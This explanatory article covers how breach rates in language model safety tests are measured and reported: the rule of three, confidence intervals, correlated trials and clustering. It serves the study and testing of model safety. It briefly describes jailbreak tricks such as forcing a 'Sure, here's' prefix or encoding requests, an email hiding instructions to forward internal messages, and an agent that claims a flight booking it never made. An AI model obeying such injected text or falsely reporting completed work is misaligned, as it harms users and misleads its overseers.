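# Reporting breach rates in language model safety comparisons: the rule of three, trial counts, decoding settings and reproducibility

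## What a breach rate measures

A breach rate is the share of trials in a safety test in which a language model did something it should have refused or resisted. A language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece from those it scores as likely. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with malware or poisons. Developers, academic researchers and government institutes then test how well this training works. Comparison tables report the breach rate as a percentage.

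Research papers mostly call the breach rate the attack success rate, or ASR. VentureBeat, a technology news site, used "breach rate" in an article on attacks against Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. Some publishers report the complement, so a higher figure is better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Opus 5, gives a "harmless response rate" of 96.34% on harmful requests, which is a breach rate of 3.66%.

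### One trial, step by step

A trial begins with a test case, a single request or scenario such as asking for help building a phishing website. The tester sends it to the model with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product's operator places before the user's message. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write this step as R = L(P; φ), where the system L turns the prompt P into a response R under a configuration φ. The configuration covers the system prompt, the length limit and the settings that control how the model picks its words.

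The model then generates a response. Most systems choose each piece of text partly at random, so the same request can get a refusal on one run and a full answer on the next. A judge labels the response 1 for a breach or 0 for no breach. The judge may be a person, a simple rule such as checking for a stock refusal phrase, or another language model, and all of them make mistakes that shift the rate. *Inspect*, the UK AI Security Institute's free software for running such tests, calls these parts the dataset, which holds the cases; the solver, which gets a response from the model; and the scorer, which grades it.

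Trials run longer when the system under test is an agent, a model that uses tools such as a browser or a command line over many steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of a trial from its outcome. A flight-booking agent may write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation. In a safety test, an agent may likewise write that it will send private files to an attacker and then fail to send them. Whether that counts as a breach depends on whether the judge checks what the agent wrote or whether the files were sent.

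The breach rate is the average of the labels:

$$\text{breach rate} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i) = \frac{\text{breaches}}{\text{trials}}$$

Here n is the number of trials, P_i is the request in trial i, R_i is the response, and J is the judge's label. Suppose a tester runs Model A and Model B on the same 100 distinct test cases and collects one response per case from each. Model A breaches 0 times and Model B breaches 4 times, so their breach rates are 0% and 4%.

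The denominator in that example is beyond dispute, but published tests are often less simple. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 as a coding agent against an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. With the model's reasoning mode on and no extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000. Those successes fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or 32.5%. Both rates are correct, but a trial is one attempt in the first and a whole scenario in the second, which counts as breached if any of its 200 attempts succeeds.

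Jailbreak research usually counts in the second way, although the name suggests otherwise. "Attack success rate" sounds like a share of attacks, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the number is a share of goals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out a common version:

$$\widehat{\text{ASR}}_{J,K} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{at least one of up to } K \text{ responses to case } i \text{ is a breach}\big]$$

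K is the attempt budget, the number of responses the test allows per case. At K = 1, the formula reduces to the plain average. If a rate is published without its K, readers can't tell which of the two quantities it is.

### The kinds of test that report one

The simplest tests give the model harmful requests without modifying them. Anthropic's test covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, and a response passes if it does not help with the harm.

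Jailbreak tests use prompts that an attacker has reworked to get past the model's refusals. The attacker might add an instruction to begin the answer with "Sure, here's", or encode the request to disguise it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's jailbreak tests on cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. If every reply other than a refusal counts as a breach, the breach rates are 8.5% and 41%.

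Prompt injection works through material that an agent reads while doing a task. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise an email that contains hidden text telling it to forward all recent internal messages. The user has done nothing wrong, and the breach occurs if the agent obeys the email. Breach rates for prompt injection vary widely with the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment, but that a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a system through a graphical interface.

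### The measured rate and the estimand

A tester wants a breach rate that holds beyond the 100 prompts in the test. Statisticians call the true value of that rate the estimand, and Model B's 4% is an estimate of it. Similarly, *evalci (2026)*, which presents a software library for comparing test results, treats an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy result.

The tester also needs to state which true value they want to estimate. *New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) about its publication AI 800-3, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the broader universe of similar questions. Model B's fixed-set rate is the rate at which it would breach on these same 100 cases if the tester ran them repeatedly. Its generalized rate is the rate on all cases of that kind,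 including those nobody has written yet. If a model always gave the same reply to the same input, a single run would determine the fixed-set rate, but the generalized rate would still be uncertain.

The choice affects conclusions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, NIST found wider intervals for generalized accuracy, and some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed set but not on the broader universe. A claim such as "Model A resists jailbreaks" is about the broader universe.

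*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats a test's questions as a random sample from a hypothetical, infinite and unseen super-population. The sample average then estimates the super-population average, and textbook formulas give the likely error. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and people who build safety tests often choose cases deliberately. One of the prompt injection tests in Anthropic's system card uses 1,130 attacks from a public competition, and its builders kept attacks that transferred well from one model to another. Because these attacks have a record of working, the breach rate on that set probably overstates how often an average attack would succeed. It may also understate what an attacker could do with an attack tailored to the model being tested.

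Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to specify the estimand in writing, in three parts: a criterion for what counts as a breach, a distribution of harmful goals, and the conditions, such as the attacker's information and resources. In the actual test, the judge stands in for the criterion and the test cases stand in for the distribution, and either can be a poor substitute. They found that a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts includes a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the set's ten prompts on political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly permissible. The test counts an answer to the dating question as a breach even though nothing is wrong with answering it, so a high rate on that set is weak evidence of danger.

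Precision alone does not make a breach rate useful, either. Their deliberately silly example is a test that counts a response as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could measure that rate to three decimal places, but it would not measure safety.

### What a confidence interval covers

Even with good cases and a perfect judge, 100 trials involve luck. A different draw of 100 cases, or a second run on the same ones, could have produced 2 breaches or 7. A confidence interval is a range around the measured rate that shows how much room this kind of luck leaves. Miller gives the usual recipe for a score that is either 0 or 1. With p as the measured rate,

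$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{p(1-p)/n}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = p \pm 1.96 \times \text{standard error}$$

For Model B, p is 0.04 and n is 100, so the standard error is about 2 percentage points and the interval runs from 0.2% to 7.8%. The recipe assumes a fair number of events, and four breaches is few. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin) gives a better range, about 1.1% to 9.9%. The recipe fails for Model A because p is 0, which makes the standard error 0 and reduces the interval to a single point, wrongly implying that the model never breaches.

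The "95%" describes how often the method produces an interval containing the true rate over many repetitions. Suppose Model B's true rate is 4%, and a thousand teams each draw 100 fresh cases and run the test once. Only about 200 teams will see exactly 4 breaches, while some 230 will see 2 or fewer and a little over 100 will see 7 or more. If each team computes its own exact interval, about 960 of the intervals will contain 4%. The teams whose intervals miss it are those that saw no breaches and those that saw nine or more. The exact method is conservative, so the count is nearer 960 than 950.

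Model B's true rate is a fixed number, so the interval from 1.1% to 9.9% either contains it or does not. The 95% is not the probability that the true rate lies in this particular interval, though people commonly read it that way. Calculating that probability requires a Bayesian method, in which the tester states beforehand how plausible each possible rate is. If the test were repeated many times, usually fewer than 95% of the repeats would give a rate inside this interval, because chance affects each repeat as well as the original test.

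The interval also covers only sampling luck. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish reliability, which intervals address, from validity, which they do not. Anthropic reports a breach rate of 3.66% (±0.16 points) on harmful requests for Claude Opus 5 without a system prompt. In the company's consumer app, with the app's system prompt, the rate was 1.46%. The change of set-up moved the rate by 2.2 points, more than ten times the margin. Some of the difference may come from the reasoning mode, which was always on in the app and on for only part of the other test.

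### What the headline leaves out

A newspaper might report the hypothetical test under the headline "Model A safe, Model B 4% unsafe". Real coverage comes close to this. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* is based on a rate of 0% across 129 test scenarios. The article explains, though its headline does not, that the rate is 0% only with two added layers of protective software. Without them it is 3.7%, worse than the 0.93% of another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5.

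Chouldechova and colleagues sort such statements into descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims, and the hypothetical headline makes an evaluative claim without the other two. "Model A breached in 0 of 100 trials" is descriptive, and true. "Model A breaches less often than Model B on requests of this kind" is inferential, and requires an estimand and a calculation. "Model A is safe" is evaluative, and requires both of those plus an argument that this rate is a sensible measure of safety. "4% unsafe" is an even stranger claim, because the 4% is a share of one set of test cases, not of users or conversations.

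A reader of the headline cannot answer any of these questions:

- How high could Model A's true rate be after no breaches in 100 trials? (The rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3%.)
- Were the 100 cases really separate pieces of evidence, or were some of them rewordings of each other?
- How did the models choose their words, and would Model A still stand at zero if every case had ten attempts, or a hundred?
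- Who or what judged the responses, and how often was the judge wrong?
- Which exact version of each model did the tester run, under which system prompt and with which safeguards, and could someone else rerun the test?
- Is a gap of four breaches in 100 enough to show that Model A is safer than Model B?
- What do the two rates imply about the models in daily use, with real users and real attackers?
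- Which of these facts do reporting standards require, and how many published benchmarks supply them?

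## What zero breaches can show: the rule of three

Model A breached in 0 of 100 trials. This result rules out a true breach rate of 50%, which would make 100 clean trials in a row practically impossible. It is almost no evidence against a rate of 1 in 10,000, because a clean run would be almost certain at that rate. The rule of three quickly estimates the highest rate that is still plausible after a clean run. After zero breaches in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, which is 3% for Model A.

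### Deriving the bound

Call the true breach rate p. A single trial ends without a breach with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all end without one with probability (1 − p)^n. For 100 trials, that probability is 37% if the true rate is 1%, 13% if it is 2%, 4.8% if it is 3% and 0.6% if it is 5%. Luck becomes a worse explanation of the clean run as the rate rises. The 95% bound is the rate at which a clean run has a probability of exactly 5%:

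$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With n = 100 this gives 2.95%. Taking logarithms of both sides gives the shortcut. The result is n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 2.996/n. The rule rounds 2.996 up to 3, which applies at 95% confidence. At 99% confidence the number is 4.6, and Model A's bound rises to 4.5%.

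| Clean trials | Exact bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% |

The shortcut always errs on the high side, and the error is noticeable only in small tests.

### How many clean trials a claim needs

A tester can also solve the equation for n, to find how many clean trials it takes to push the bound below a target:

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

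| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Rate below 10% | 29 |
| Rate below 5% | 59 |
| Rate below 1% | 299 |
| Rate below 0.1% | 2,995 |
| Rate below 0.01% | 29,956 |

Lowering the claimed limit on the breach rate tenfold takes about ten times as many trials, and these counts hold only if no breach occurs. After one breach, the tester needs 473 trials in total, not 299, to claim a rate below 1%. Even if a model's true rate is 0.1%, a run of 299 trials has a 26% chance of containing at least one breach and so failing to support that claim.

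The rule of three gives upper bounds for the zero breach rates in the previous section. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in a coding environment, so its upper bound is 1.5% per attempt. Claude Opus 5, with its added protective software, had no breaches in 129 browser scenarios, so its upper bound is 2.3% per scenario. Both bounds hold only if the trials were independent.

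The upper bound is also higher for any subset of the cases. If Model A's 100 cases cover ten kinds of harm with ten cases each, the 3% bound applies to the mixture as a whole. For any single kind, such as requests about poisons, zero breaches in ten cases gives a bound of 26%.

*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested six open-weight models with 100 jailbreak prompts each. Four models refused every prompt, and the paper's table lists their attack success rate as 0.00% with no interval. With 100 trials, the measured rate can only change in whole percentage points, so the two decimal places overstate its precision. The true rate could be anywhere up to about 3%.

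### The rule's origin in medicine

Statisticians worked the rule out for medicine, where a new treatment often has a short and spotless record. Louis published a note on the problem in *The American Statistician* in 1981. Two years later Hanley and Lippman-Hand brought the rule to doctors in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

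*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example about contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The standard agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. In a report on a new agent, none of 167 patients had the reaction. The rule of three puts the new agent's risk at no more than 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the standard one. If the new agent were as dangerous as the standard one, a group of 167 patients would still have no reactions 78% of the time. Showing that it is less dangerous would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction.

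If a model's breach rate is 1%, a successor with the same breach rate will still complete 100 trials without a breach more than a third of the time.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) presented the rule to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when keyhole surgery was spreading and some surgeons were claiming series of operations with no deaths, or even no complications. They advised using 3/n for series of more than 30 operations.

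Later work mostly adjusts the formula. *A Look at the Rule of Three* (Jovanovic and Levy, 1997) examines how well the rule holds in small samples and proposes alternatives. In *Letters to the Editor* (Browne and Eddings, 2002), Browne calculated that 3/n overstates the exact limit by 7.8% at n = 20 and by about 2% at n = 80, and he suggested 3/(n + 1.7) as a closer approximation. His letter also gave the exact formula as 1 − 0.95^(1/n), with 0.95 where 0.05 belongs, and Winkler corrected it in a reply. For Model A, the mistaken formula gives a bound of 0.05%, nearly 60 times too low. Anyone who computes the bound in a script can catch this error by checking that 100 trials with no breaches give about 3%.

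### One-sided and two-sided limits

The rule of three gives only an upper limit on the breach rate, so it puts the whole 5% allowance for error on the upper side. Most published confidence intervals are two-sided and allow 2.5% for error on each side. The upper limit of the exact two-sided (Clopper-Pearson) interval is the breach rate at which a run with no breaches has a probability of 2.5%. For 0 breaches in 100 trials, that is 1 − 0.025^(1/100), or 3.6%.

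Since no rate can be below zero, the 2.5% on the lower side goes unused. GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* notes that the "95%" interval gives 97.5% confidence in this case.

The textbook formula in the previous section computes the standard error from the measured rate. Wilson's method instead takes each candidate true rate p, computes the standard error that p would produce, and keeps p if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. When the measured rate is zero, the highest p that survives satisfies

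$$p = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{1.96^2}{n + 1.96^2}$$

With zero breaches in 100 trials, the upper limit of Wilson's 95% interval is 3.7%. Wilson's interval covers the true rate about 95% of the time on average, but its coverage can be slightly lower at particular true rates. The exact interval's coverage is never below 95% and is usually higher.

Model A's upper limit is therefore 3.0%, 3.6% or 3.7%, each a correct result of a standard method. The one-sided version of Wilson's method gives a fourth figure, 2.6%. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) show in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* that, among the popular non-Bayesian methods, only the one-sided exact limit leads to 3/n. A report that gives a "95% upper limit" should name the method, because the choice can change the figure by more than a percentage point.

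The tester should also choose the method before seeing the results. If a tester uses two-sided intervals throughout a table but switches to the rule of three for zeros because its bound is lower, the share of intervals that contain the true rate falls to about 94% at a true rate of 3%. The switch also gives the model with zero breaches a narrower range than the others, which the data don't justify.

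### Why two common methods give 0% to 0%

The textbook normal interval shrinks to a single point at zero breaches because its standard error is then 0, as happened for Model A in the previous section. It is also poor just above zero. For 1 breach in 100 trials, it runs from −1% to 3%, even though a breach rate cannot be negative.

The bootstrap fails for a different reason. It estimates uncertainty by drawing many samples from the observed results, with replacement, and measuring how much the rate varies between them. The percentile version takes the middle 95% of those rates as the interval. Model A's observed results are 100 zeros, so every sample is also 100 zeros, and the interval is 0% to 0% however many samples the tester draws. Dinu and Zeba (2026), in *Cortex*, use this kind of bootstrap to score attacks on coding agents, resampling whole test cases rather than single attempts. They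 warn that the zero-width interval produced by identical values is not evidence that the true rate is certain, and they also report a Wilson interval.

| 95% method | 0 of 100 | 4 of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, two-sided | 0% to 0% | 0.2% to 7.8% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 1% to 8% |
| Wilson, two-sided | 0% to 3.7% | 1.6% to 9.8% |
| Exact (Clopper-Pearson), two-sided | 0% to 3.6% | 1.1% to 9.9% |
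| Exact, one-sided | up to 2.95% | up to 8.9% |

With four breaches, the normal and bootstrap intervals no longer have zero width, but their upper limits are still about two percentage points below those of the Wilson and exact methods. The upper limit usually matters most in a safety test, so either the Wilson or the exact interval is the better default for low breach rates. Pratap and colleagues chose Wilson because several of their rates were near 0 or 1. The exact interval suits a tester who wants guaranteed coverage of at least 95% and accepts a slightly wider interval.

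### The bound and the likely rate

The 3% is the highest breach rate that is plausible for Model A given the data, so it would be wrong to report it as the model's breach rate. A run with no breaches is far more probable at lower rates. Quigley, Revie and Dawson, in *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, discuss a hospital that moved 100 low-risk heart patients to ordinary beds and saw no harm. They call the 3% a worst case and argue that decision-makers also want a sense of the most likely risk, which is much closer to zero.

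Estimating the most likely risk requires a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior, the tester's view of how plausible each rate was before the test. The simplest is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. After n trials with no breaches, the 95% point of the updated distribution is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), or about 3/(n + 1). For Model A that is 2.9%, so someone who accepts the uniform prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 2.9%, which a confidence interval alone does not justify. The updated distribution also gives a 64% probability that the rate is below 1%, and its mean is about 1%.

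The agreement with the rule of three depends on the choice of prior. Statisticians also use the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0% and 100% and lowers Model A's 95% point to about 1.9%. Winkler and colleagues show that other supposedly neutral priors in the same family can bring the figure arbitrarily close to zero. The uniform prior gives even odds, before any data, that the rate is above 50%, which is absurd for the contrast agent.

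They recommend basing the prior on real knowledge instead. For the contrast agent they chose a prior with an average risk of 0.15%, the old agent's rate, and a 95% chance that the risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients with no events, the 95% upper limit was 0.11%, against 1.8% from the rule of three. Most of that difference comes from the prior, because a sample of 167 gives little information about a risk of one or two in a thousand.

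Testers of language models have weaker grounds for such a prior. The six models that Pratap and colleagues tested had breach rates of 0%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 24% and 56% on the same prompts, so results from similar systems do not suggest a narrow range. A developer who starts with a strong belief that its model is safe will also end a clean run with much the same belief, slightly strengthened. It is better for a published comparison to report the number of breaches and trials with a bound that depends on no prior, and let readers apply their own. Eddings, the other letter-writer in 2002, similarly argued for reporting how probable the data are at each possible rate. If the true rate equals the rule of three's bound, a clean run is 20 times less probable than if the true rate is zero. Winkler replied that few readers can do the rest of the calculation themselves, so researchers should also commit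 to a prior and show how much the answer depends on it.

Quigley and colleagues prefer a quick point estimate of 2/(5n), which for Model A is 0.4%. They apply it to a hospital that changed its treatment of sepsis and then saw no preventable deaths in 50 patients, where the national figure was 1 in 100. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 6%, too high to show any improvement. Their formula gives 0.8%, and they conclude that the change reduced the risk. That conclusion is too strong, because 50 patients would have included no preventable deaths about 60% of the time even if nothing had changed. A point estimate can be a reasonable single guess, but it can't show improvement from such a small sample with no deaths.

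Using the rule-of-three bound as if it were the rate can make a danger look smaller, even though the bound seems cautious. Winkler and colleagues took up the subject when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule of three for the test's false alarm rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the average false alarm rate from an informed prior gave 5.3%. Similarly, if a developer enters 3% as the breach rate of an old model that scored 0 of 100, a successor with a breach rate of 2% looks like an improvement, though the old model's true rate may have been far lower.

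Cook explains in *First time seeing a rare event* that a run with no events gives good absolute accuracy but no relative accuracy. Model A's true breach rate is probably within 3 percentage points of zero, but it could be 2% or 0.002%, so the run can't support a claim that Model A is "ten times safer" than another model.

A run with no breaches also does not guarantee that the next run will have none. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005), in *Statistical Inference for the Occurrence Probability of Rare Events*, read the rule as a reminder that three events could well occur among another n patients. Tuyl and colleagues object to treating three as a 95% limit for the second run, because the bound applies to the underlying rate and the second run has its own random variation. Suppose two runs of 100 trials produce four breaches in total and the true rate is the same in both. Each breach was equally likely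 to fall in either run, so the chance that all four fell in the second is 1 in 16, or 6.25%. With five breaches it is 1 in 32, or about 3%. The limit for the second run is therefore nearer four than three. A researcher who repeats Model A's test and finds three breaches has not shown that the first tester made a mistake.

### The conditions behind the bound

O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, a page from a statistics textbook, says the rule requires independent events, only two possible outcomes, and a constant probability. The second condition is easy to meet, because the judge labels each trial 1 or 0. Independence often fails in safety tests. If Model A's 100 prompts were ten prompts reworded ten times each, they could provide little more evidence than ten trials, with a bound near 26%.

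If the breach probability varies between prompts, 3% remains a valid upper bound on the average rate over the cases, because for a given average, a clean run is most probable when every case has the same rate. It is not a bound on the rate for the worst case. Suppose one of Model A's 100 requests succeeds half the time and the other 99 never succeed. The average rate is 0.5%, and a single pass through the cases has no breaches half the time, but an attacker who knew which request worked would succeed on about half of their tries.

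The bound also holds only for the kind of trial that produced it. When Pratap and colleagues spread harmful requests over four messages, the four models that refused all 100 single prompts had breach rates of 5%, 21%, 35% and 76%, even with a monitor in place to detect attacks. These rates are consistent with a 3% bound for single prompts.

The tester must also fix the number of trials in advance and publish the result whatever it is. A model with a true breach rate of 3% has a 4.8% chance of producing no breaches in 100 trials. If a developer draws 20 fresh sets of 100 cases and publishes only the best run, the chance that at least one run has no breaches is 62%. Selection can also happen without any intent to mislead. In a comparison of 50 models that all have a true rate of 3%, two or three will probably score zero, and a headline calling them the "safest" would be reporting a difference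 due to luck.

Finally, the bound holds only if the judge detects every breach. If the judge misses one breach in five, Model A's bound rises from 2.95% to 3.7%.

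## Counting trials that are not independent

Model A's 3% bound comes from 100 different cases with one response each. Another tester could also report 0 breaches in 100 trials after running 20 cases five times each, or after sending one request 100 times. The rule of three gives 3% for all three tests, but that 3% is an upper bound on a different breach rate in each.

Sending one request 100 times without a breach shows that it rarely works under these settings. For estimating how often other requests work, the 100 runs count as one clean trial, for which the exact upper bound is 95%. Running 20 cases five times each without a breach limits the average rate over those 20 cases to 3%, provided that the model's random choices differ from run to run. A claim about cases outside the set rests on only 20 cases.

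| Test with 0 breaches in 100 trials | Bound on the average rate for these cases | Cautious bound for new cases of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, one run each | 3% | 3% |
| 20 cases, five runs each | 3% | 14% |
| 1 case, 100 runs | 3% | 95% |

The last column assumes that the tester drew the cases at random from the wider population. The denominator for a claim is the number of units the tester drew independently from the population the claim describes. That is the number of cases for a claim about new cases, and the number of responses for a claim about new responses to one fixed case. A report should give the number of cases, the runs per case and the attempts per run separately, because readers can't recover them from a total.

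Developers' own figures mix these units. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) compares zero and near-zero results from several developers. OpenAI's result came from repeated runs of one task. Anthropic's denominator was the number of tasks, with 30 attempts each, and the denominator in Google's Gemini report was the number of challenges, with 5 to 30 attempts each. A "0%" with no denominator is worse, since it may be a small number rounded down. The comparison used the earliest qualifying document from each developer, so it doesn't show how common these practices are.

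### The design effect

Five runs of one case usually provide more information than one run but less than five independent runs. The amount depends on r, the correlation between the labels of two runs of the same case. This correlation is 0 if every case is equally likely to breach, and 1 if each case breaches either every time or never.

Suppose a tester runs each case m times and adds up the labels for one case. If σ² is the variance of a single label, the sum has variance mσ² from the individual runs plus m(m − 1)rσ² from the pairs of runs. Independent runs would give only mσ². The ratio of the two is the design effect, and dividing the number of trials by it gives the effective sample size:

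$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)r, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r}$$

For 20 cases with five runs each and no breaches:

| r | Design effect | Effective n | 3/n | Exact bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 56 | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 33 | 9% | 8.6% |
| 1 | 5 | 20 | 15% | 13.9% |

The design effect is defined in terms of variance, so applying it to a run with no breaches gives an approximate bound that errs on the cautious side. The beta-binomial model, which draws each case's breach probability from a beta distribution, gives a bound of about 6.4% when r is 0.5.

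However many runs the tester adds, the effective sample size cannot exceed the number of cases divided by r. At r = 0.5, the limit for a set of 20 cases is 40 independent trials. Running each case 100 times, for 2,000 responses in all, gives an effective sample size of 39.6.

Even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective number of trials when m is large. In Anthropic's coding test of Claude Opus 5, the roughly 45 successful attempts fell in 13 of the 40 scenarios. If they had been scattered at random, they would have reached about 27 scenarios. If r were only 0.02, the 8,000 attempts would give as much information as about 1,600 independent ones.

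### When every result is zero

If some trials breach, a tester can estimate r from the data by comparing the variation between cases with the overall variation in labels. If none breach, both quantities are zero and their ratio is undefined. Software that then sets r = 0 would treat all 100 trials as independent without evidence.

One option is to take r from other tests. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated runs on a coding benchmark. With five runs per case, that range makes the 100 trials worth 21 to 30 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 when models rated the same items ten times, so the ten ratings were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Neither paper measured breaches, and correlations among rare breaches could be quite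 different.

Evidence from safety tests is thinner. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that load reusable skills, ran the same 60 cases three times under one configuration. The number of successful attacks was identical across the three runs in 16 of 30 risk categories, and in 27 it differed by at most one. A high correlation would produce this pattern, but the categories averaged only two cases each, so the counts could not vary much, and equal counts don't prove that the same cases breached.

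The cautious denominator after a run with no breaches is therefore the number of cases. For the 20-case test, the headline bound should be 14%, and a tester who believes r is lower can give the 9% beside it with the assumption stated. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), which tests how often an automated evaluation raises a false signal, also bases its main limit on independent units. It found no false signals in 20 independent components and reported an upper limit of 13.9%, below the 20% tolerance it had set beforehand. A finer breakdown of the same data gave 0 of 54 and a limit of 5.4%, which the paper presents as descriptive only.

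### Prompts that resemble each other

Different test cases can also overlap, as when a tester rewords one attack several times. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. They converted prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together, and computed the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for tight clumps. All 15 prompt sets scored above 0.6, and a set of hidden-instruction attacks from Garak, a vulnerability scanner for language models, scored 0.88. Treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

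Overlap between prompts can invalidate a sample-size calculation. Kaur (2026), of the research arm of the security company APIsec, argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that clean benchmarks deserve more credit than critics give them where harm is fairly common. At a harm rate of 1%, 299 prompts keep the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5%. A clean run of 138 prompts halves the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate, and 458 prompts cut them tenfold. AdvBench has 520 harmful prompts, enough to meet all three thresholds. But the calculation assumes approximately independent trials. If AdvBench's prompts overlapped as much as the sets that Llewellyn and colleagues tested, they would be worth between 93 and 400 independent prompts, which would meet none of the thresholds at the low end and two at the high end.

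### Averaging, clustered errors and resampling

When a test does produce breaches, the simplest remedy is to average by case before computing the standard error. The tester calculates the share of runs that breach for each case and treats the 20 shares as 20 data points. Suppose two of the 20 cases breach on all five runs and the other 18 never do. The breach rate is 10%. Pooling all 100 labels gives a standard error of 3 percentage points, while averaging by case gives about 7.

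Miller made this argument for language model evaluations in general in 2024. Repeated answers to the same question are not independent draws, so the standard error should be computed from question-level averages. In his example, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, which gives the design effect with r = 1/3. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance of the average score by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

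For questions that come in related groups, Miller uses clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. It adds up how far the scores in each cluster lie from the average, squares each cluster's total D, and sums the squares over all clusters:

$$D_c = \sum_{i}(s_{i,c}-\bar{s}), \qquad SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c} D_c^2}$$

Here s with subscripts i and c is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. If the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together, their distances from the average add up instead of cancelling, and the error grows. Using Anthropic's models, Miller found clustered errors 3.05 times the naive ones on DROP, where many questions concern the same passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which translates 250 maths questions into ten languages, the ratio was 1.88. This is a design effect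 of about 3.5, so the 2,500 questions gave as much information as about 700 independent ones. A safety test that translates each harmful request into several languages has the same structure.

Resampling whole cases also accounts for correlated trials, without a formula. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, bootstraps its 90 cases 10,000 times and keeps every instance of a drawn case together. Drawing instances individually would make the interval too narrow if results within a case are correlated. *evalci* computes clustered standard errors for repeated answers from per-item results, so a tester who saved only the final percentages can't use it.

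All of these methods give an interval of zero width when a run has no breaches, so the tester still has to count cases and use an exact or Wilson limit.

### Mixed models and NIST AI 800-3

Mixed models explicitly estimate the differences between cases. In a generalized linear mixed model, the log-odds of success on a question depend on the language model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the difficulties come from a distribution that the mixed model estimates. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026, NIST AI 800-3) compares this approach with ordinary averages, using simulated data and the results of 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

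The comparison depends on which of NIST's two accuracies the tester is estimating. For benchmark accuracy, which covers only the fixed set of questions, the textbook standard error gives intervals that are too wide because it includes variation from sampling the questions. For generalized accuracy, the same formula is valid, and running each question several times makes the estimate more precise. The mixed model narrowed the intervals for generalized accuracy further. All the methods produced similar point estimates, so the choice of method mainly affects the reported uncertainty.

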